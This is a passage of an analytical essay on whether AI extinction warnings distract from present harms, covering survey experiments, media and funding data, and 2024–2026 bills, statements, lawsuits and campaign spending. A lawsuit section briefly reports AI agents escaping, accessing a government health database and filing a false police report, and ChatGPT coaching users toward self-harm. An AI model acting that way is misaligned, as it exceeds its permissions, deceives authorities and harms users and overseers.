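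The third step doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose a newspaper runs 10 stories a month about AI's dangers, eight of them about present harms. After a famous scientist warns of extinction, it runs 20, of which 12 are about present harms. Their share has fallen from 80% to 60%, but readers see four more of them, and the space came from other subjects, such as house prices. The critics could still be right if, without the warning, the newspaper would have run 16 stories about present harms.

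The argument therefore depends on a comparison with a world without the warnings. Researchers can create that comparison for individual readers by showing warnings to some and not to others. They can't do this with the whole press or a parliament, so they have to compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the warnings.

### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest test on individual readers. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

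Hoes and Gilardi assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about its immediate harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ.

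Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed their ratings.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
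| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they were testing 69 hypotheses. Even if there were no real effects, about three of the 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

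The warnings made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimated effects on concern about immediate harms were increases, including the only one that clearly passed the threshold for statistical significance. People who had just read about extinction were, if anything, slightly more worried about the harms critics feared they would forget.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May. The distraction argument predicts such a drop, since job losses may look less serious to somebody who has just read about the end of humanity. It narrowly missed the threshold after adjustment, and it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and people rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The June p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a true drop of more than about 0.2 would be surprising. But Hoes and Gilardi recruited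 only Americans in June, so they did not repeat the British half of the May experiment.

People in the June experiment considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely, whatever they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy groups that want the public to push for AI rules, tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Existential risk was the weakest theme, and jobs and children were the strongest. Warnings that hold people's attention so poorly are unlikely to distract them much from other concerns.

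### What the experiments leave open

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction warnings make people care less about bias, but not whether the warnings leave people with less time to read about it. An extinction story in a real newspaper takes the place of another story, but the extinction headlines in the experiments didn't replace any others, because the comparison group read no headlines.

The rating scales also did not force a choice, since a participant could give every danger a 9. The June participants rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate harms, which suggests that they were not using the scale to compare the size of the dangers. The two earlier experiments included rankings, which do force a choice, and questions about signing a petition. Hoes and Gilardi dropped both from the June experiment and based their conclusion on the three ratings.

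Participants answered shortly after reading the headlines, so the results don't show what months of such headlines would do. Most had also lived through a year of extinction warnings by February 2024, so the experiments could measure only the effect of five more.

Most importantly, the participants were members of the public, while the critics' complaint is mostly about editors, foundations and legislators. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment on those groups. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, counts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves agenda-setting, funding and the attention of regulators as open questions.

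Hoes was careful when the University of Zurich announced the study, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present ones. The paper's title is worded less carefully, and some readers on the safety side went further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, says the distraction claim "simply is not true".

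A much smaller experiment, done as a project for a course on AI safety, points the same way. Among 82 respondents, those more concerned about AI safety tended to be more concerned about bias as well (a correlation of 0.28). People who answered the safety questions first were no less worried about bias and were more supportive of policies against it. With only 82 people, the experiment could have detected only a large distraction effect. Still, if the public had split into a safety camp and an ethics camp, one would expect a negative correlation.

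### An audience that chose to come

A study from Harvard shows why it matters that Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to groups at random. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk there based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

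The audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The starting figures mostly reflect who chose to attend a talk with that title.

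Self-selection affects the change as well as the starting point. About 180 people attended, but only 89 answered both surveys. Another 40 answered only the first, and some may have left because the talk did not persuade them. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. There was also no comparison group, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from that of sitting in a room where nearly everyone agrees. Newcomers' estimates moved most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs.

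The survey did not ask about present harms, so it can't show whether Soares distracted anyone from them. But warnings might also distract from present harms by changing the careers of people in an audience like this one. The student in Ahmed and her colleagues' account, who joined a reading group and ended up in a safety career, could not also spend that career auditing hiring software. Five headlines on a screen are a poor test of an effect that works through a few people's choice of job. Without the warnings, though, the same student might have gone into finance rather than work on present harms.

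### Coverage, money and laws

In 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and leans towards the safety side, collected evidence from outside the laboratory on whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues rely on it in their own case against the distraction argument.

Grunewald found that Google searches for most critics of AI's present harms, and for their organisations, held steady or rose after the warnings of spring 2023. He also estimated how much interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, rose with interest in existential risk, while searches for copyright fell. The estimates assume that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is unrealistic.

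Foundations also kept funding work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its grants to Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations take months to approve grants, so some of these decisions may predate the extinction warnings. The evidence also stops at the end of 2023.

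*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify 16,312 English-language news articles that reported negative effects of AI. The articles came from 27 countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024.

| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, including lost jobs | 25.3% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
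| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental harm | 1.9% |

Existential risk got about half as much coverage as discrimination alone. Environmental harm, one of the objections in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, got about a quarter as much as existential risk, so critics who care most about energy and water have the best grounds for feeling ignored. The figures are approximate, because the model put about 15% of a test sample in a clearly wrong category. They show that extinction did not dominate the news, but because they are totals for nearly three years, they don't show whether stories about bias became rarer in the months when extinction was most prominent.

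Policymakers continued to address present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California, where in 2024 the governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of 18 American state committees on AI and found that none discussed AI pursuing its own goals, although 48% of the research literature they used for comparison did. The committees discussed AI's benefits at length and its risks briefly. After the 2024 election, the Trump administration began dismantling Biden's AI policies, which it called barriers to innovation. In American policy, the hope of profiting from AI seems to have drawn more attention away from present harms than the fear of extinction did.

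The critics' strongest evidence comes from international meetings. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, argue that the Bletchley Park summit and the G7's talks on AI created a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers had already documented. Three of the summit's four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and the fourth concerned democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a global meeting naturally takes up global dangers, as climate summits discuss warming rather than local air pollution. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers to show how much the summit had left out. Their review establishes neglect but doesn't show that the fear of extinction caused it, since they did not measure how much attention governments would otherwise have given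 these harms.

### The reply

People who still believe the distraction argument can accept nearly all of this, because they are more concerned with who sets the agenda than with public opinion. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that shared visions of AI's risks shape what institutions fund and regulate. This could happen even if public opinion did not change.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, give the most detailed version of the case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to the longtermist method of setting priorities. Under that method, they argue, no present harm can score as high as a risk of extinction, so "one framework is designed to override the other".

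They also describe how the method gains influence. They report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

The point about method applies to some funders, such as Dev in the earlier example of a foundation's budget. But Ben counted only people now alive and also chose control research over the hospital audit, so giving up longtermism would not remove the conflict.

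The evidence on influence is weaker. A fellow in a senator's office shows access, but showing distraction would also require evidence that somebody dropped or delayed a protection against present harms as a result. The $336 million would not necessarily have gone to AI ethics either, since a funder that came to AI because it feared a catastrophe might otherwise have spent the money on pandemics. Legislators have also resisted the warnings. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

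Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning biased text out of training data may do nothing against a system that escapes human control, so an official who can pay for only one measure has to choose. A researcher could test how often warnings of extinction determine that choice by giving officials a fixed budget to divide after they read either a warning or an article on something else.

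Even a clear result might not end the dispute. Grunewald came to think that the disagreement about distraction mattered less than the one about how large the risks are. Someone who is sure that the risk of extinction isn't real will regard any money spent on preventing it as wasted, whether or not it came out of the budget for present harms.

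## Who signs, sues and lobbies together

People who argue about AI also sign statements, sue companies, draft bills and fund election campaigns. If the camps also exist in politics, they should back different measures, and the record of who backed what is public. Signing a statement takes little effort and commits the signer to nothing further, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than a lawsuit or a donation.

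### California's bill, 2024

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over disasters such as mass deaths. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill. Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Musk, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen's investment firm, LeCun and Ng opposed it. Many opponents feared that it would make developers liable for what strangers did with "open-weight" models, which anybody can download and alter. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

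Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He argued that a law about the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because it ignored whether a system makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. An ethics researcher might have made the same argument, but here it helped the companies. Anthropic supported SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, which Newsom signed in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

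### A report and an association, 2025

The governments that met at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts published in January 2025 with Bengio as chair. Its writers included Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety and Deborah Raji, who had audited facial-analysis software with Buolamwini. Another writer was Emma Strubell, whose estimate of the carbon emissions from training models had been quoted in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". The writers put bias and loss of control under the same heading, "malfunctions", and noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is.

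The fields did collaborate on this report, but the task was easy. The report made no policy recommendations, so nobody had to choose between recommending audits of hiring software and recommending tests for deception.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell helped found and whose name refers to both communities, held its first conference in Paris the following month. A shared conference does not make the two sides equal partners when one has more money, as some of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed complained.

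### The superintelligence statement, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute then made a much stronger demand than its six-month pause of 2023. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that more than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed, and the Center for AI Safety later counted over 50,000 signatories. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon.

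Even the scientists described the text differently. Russell said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, although the text's first line contains the word "prohibition". People could sign it as a delay if they expect alignment to take a few years, or as a ban if they think nobody will ever solve alignment.

The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Ethics researchers who reject the idea of superintelligence also had reasons not to. Anyone who thinks, as Bender does, that these fears come from fantasies would be endorsing the companies' account of their own product by asking a government to ban superintelligence. Torres objected to the whole project for a different reason, and would not accept superintelligence even with a scientific consensus that it was safe. Neither argument is a reason to let the companies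 go ahead, but both are reasons to want a law about the systems that companies sell today, or about the companies' power, instead of one about a machine that doesn't exist.

### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

In late July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for help in slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed. Roughly three quarters of the first 1,134 signatories worked for Anthropic or OpenAI.

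The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They reasoned that a company that slows down alone only falls behind its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does. The blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination and were not yet asking anyone to change pace, so a researcher who saw no need for a slowdown in 2026 could sign in good conscience.

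In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI went further and called on the labs to agree immediately on a pacing framework, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website.

The distraction argument returned the same month. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that people were again talking about existential risk while neglecting "safety-critical risks that exist today". Her example was military AI, which already helps to kill people. She did not object to regulation, but she thought the companies preferred talking about existential risk to talking about surveillance, war and the environmental effects of data centres.

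### A statement against Anthropic, November 2026

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories, an unusual alliance, say the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also say it uses its reputation for safety to win over investors and staff, and conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

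| Signatory | Earlier position |
|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Guillaume Verdon | Founded e/acc, whose followers consider existential risk from AI negligible |
| Émile Torres | Traced AI safety to eugenics in "The TESCREAL Bundle" |
| Thomas Dietterich | Refused the AI Impacts survey for its "AI-doomer" questions |
| Huw Price | Rebuked *Nature* for telling people to stop talking about doomsday |
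| Steven Pinker | Thought the way to deal with a doomsday computer was not to build one |

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything". They share a distrust of Anthropic. The coalition's text contains no policy, only a call to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, so Soares can mean that nobody should build superintelligence while Verdon can mean that many competitors should build AI freely.

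The signatories' charge that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation" covers opposite complaints. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, makes a similar charge and means that the company wants rules too strict for its rivals to meet. He accused its co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports nearly the opposite allegation from the Center for AI Safety, that the company tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

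The alliance also has few accelerationists. Of the 92 people listed on the statement's website, about a fifth work for organisations that study or campaign against catastrophic AI risk, and many others are professors of mathematics, philosophy or law. Few besides Verdon are known as accelerationists, and technologists such as Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, are better described as supporters of open models. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, and the listed names may not be representative of them.

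Torres is on that list, as is Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a company that tests AI systems for harms to society. Gebru, Bender and Mitchell are not, but that doesn't show that they refused or were even asked. Critics of present harms can attack Anthropic for a reason that contradicts the statement. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that the company has focused too much on future catastrophes since its first safety policy, and too little on ordinary errors by chatbots. The Center for AI Safety instead complains that Anthropic does not act on its fear of catastrophe.

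Safety researchers who stayed silent may have had other motives. In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cite funding and careers as reasons safety groups hold back from criticising Anthropic. Hendrycks organised the statement, so this is a rival's explanation, but it is plausible because Anthropic is a major employer in the field.

The dispute has divided people who have similar fears about AI. In June, after Anthropic had called for the world to have the option of slowing AI down, the Future of Life Institute said it was "ready to work with anyone who agrees". In November its founder, Max Tegmark, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warned of extinction in public while being "pedal to the metal" in private. Dossier, a site hostile to both sides, described the dispute in *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* as being between doomers who want Anthropic to win the race and doomers who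 want to end the race.

### A lawsuit that quotes the defendants

Six days before the statement, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want an injunction barring the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their current best models (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

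They are suing under California's existing law against unfair business practices, arguing that the companies are creating a public nuisance and interfering with other people's computer systems. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with incidents that have already happened. Besides the July escape of OpenAI's agents, it cites AI agents that gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police.

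The plaintiffs then use the companies' own warnings against them. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* lists two: Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that things go "really, really badly", and Musk's remark that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". The plaintiffs also quote an Anthropic filing with the financial regulator, in which the company said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

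The citations of Amodei are weak evidence that a consumer group has adopted the safety community's p(doom), because a plaintiff can quote a belief without sharing it. If Amodei is right, the companies are risking everyone's life, and if he is wrong, they have misjudged their own product, which doesn't help their defence either. The remedy is better evidence of common purpose, because the four groups paid lawyers to ask for a single order. Two of their founders, Phil Aroneanu of Irreplaceable and Sarah Gardner of Heat Initiative, also signed the statement against Anthropic.

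The suit partly joins the two agendas. The plaintiffs want courts to hold AI companies liable under existing law, as Gebru has long wanted, but they also warn of a permanent loss of control, which Gebru considers imaginary. State governments have combined the agendas too, alleging injuries that ethics researchers might study and seeking a remedy that a safety researcher could have proposed. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes lawsuits that eight states filed against OpenAI in courts across the country, alleging that ChatGPT has coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Besides financial penalties, the states want court orders to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can align them with human values.

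Some protests remain separate. Three days before the nonprofits sued, police arrested five people at a demonstration by climate and community groups outside Anthropic's Manhattan offices. The groups feared that an AI crash would drag down the economy, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

### Bills in Congress

After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Senator Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that month. It would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits and create a federal department for AI. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the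 next Congress.

Other bills would leave development legal and have officials inspect it. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would give the federal centre for testing AI $100 million a year and make companies disclose their safety practices. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious safety bill so far and reported that the safety community was divided over whether it was good enough. Three stronger proposals had appeared by December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One would require approval before release, and another would put government evaluators inside the companies.

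A major dispute is whether a federal law should override state laws. Anthropic circulated a draft bill, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have cancelled so much state law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed the bill among the company's failings, along with its decision to drop a unilateral commitment to pause. Amodei answered by citing costly decisions in the company's defense, such as delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

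Everyone in this part of the dispute says they take catastrophe seriously. A federal law that overrides state laws would also affect people who care mostly about biased software, since state laws provide much of the protection Americans have against it.

### Money in elections

In 2025 investors and executives, including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set up Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* put the planned investment at more than $100 million. A summary by AI Directory gives Leading the Future's total as $140 million and says Public First Action, which is on the other side, had $50 million, including $20 million from Anthropic. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a Public First super PAC, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason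 for China panic*.

They fought hardest over the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. Early advertisements against him warned that such laws would "crush innovation". NPR found that groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent over $15 million for and against him by June.

Bores lost the primary, but voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. The winner, Micah Lasher, co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin, a supporter, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, but we cannot know how Bores would have done without the advertisements. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won election to the state Senate after the White House had pressed him to drop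 an AI transparency bill, according to Encode AI.

Spending divides along the dispute over how fast to develop AI. People who build or fund AI pay for both sides, while critics who want courts to punish companies for today's harms have no fund of comparable size in these contests.

### Slow against fast

Häggström hoped for an alliance of safety and ethics against the accelerationists, and American politics has come closer to it than the research literature has. Sanders, Bannon, state lawmakers of both parties, consumer groups and safety campaigners now want government to restrain AI companies. The difference between fearing a superintelligence and fearing a biased lender matters little in a vote on whether to regulate. On the other side, Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China, and Nvidia's Huang dismisses Amodei's warnings as nonsense.

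Some people blur the line by standing on both sides of it. Altman has called for slower development, while OpenAI's president helps to fund the group that attacked Bores. Leading the Future itself says it favours a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails", and Trump has expressed some openness to more of them. Guardrails can mean very little, so the positions these people take when a bill reaches a vote will be better evidence of their views than their use of the word. The statement against Anthropic has signatories on both sides, who agree about who should not hold power over AI but disagree about how fast anyone should build it.

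Among those who want regulation, the deepest disagreement is over whether companies may keep developing AI. The plaintiffs in San Francisco want a freeze, while Amodei wants testing and a slower pace, though his company, Anthropic, is still competing. A company can accept independent tests more easily than a freeze because tests let it stay in business. Data centres create a different division. Protesters who object to noise, water use or electricity bills may slow AI down without caring about alignment, and a cleaner, quieter data centre could satisfy them without easing a safety campaigner's fears.

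Open-weight models may be the hardest issue to compromise on. In July 2026, the month of the employees' letter, others in the industry published a letter on the importance of these models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Supporters see them as protection against control by a few companies, which many ethics researchers also worry about. Opponents fear that criminals will strip out the safeguards, and no regulator can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Wolf and Soares could sign the same sentence about Anthropic, but they would probably disagree on a licensing law for powerful models.
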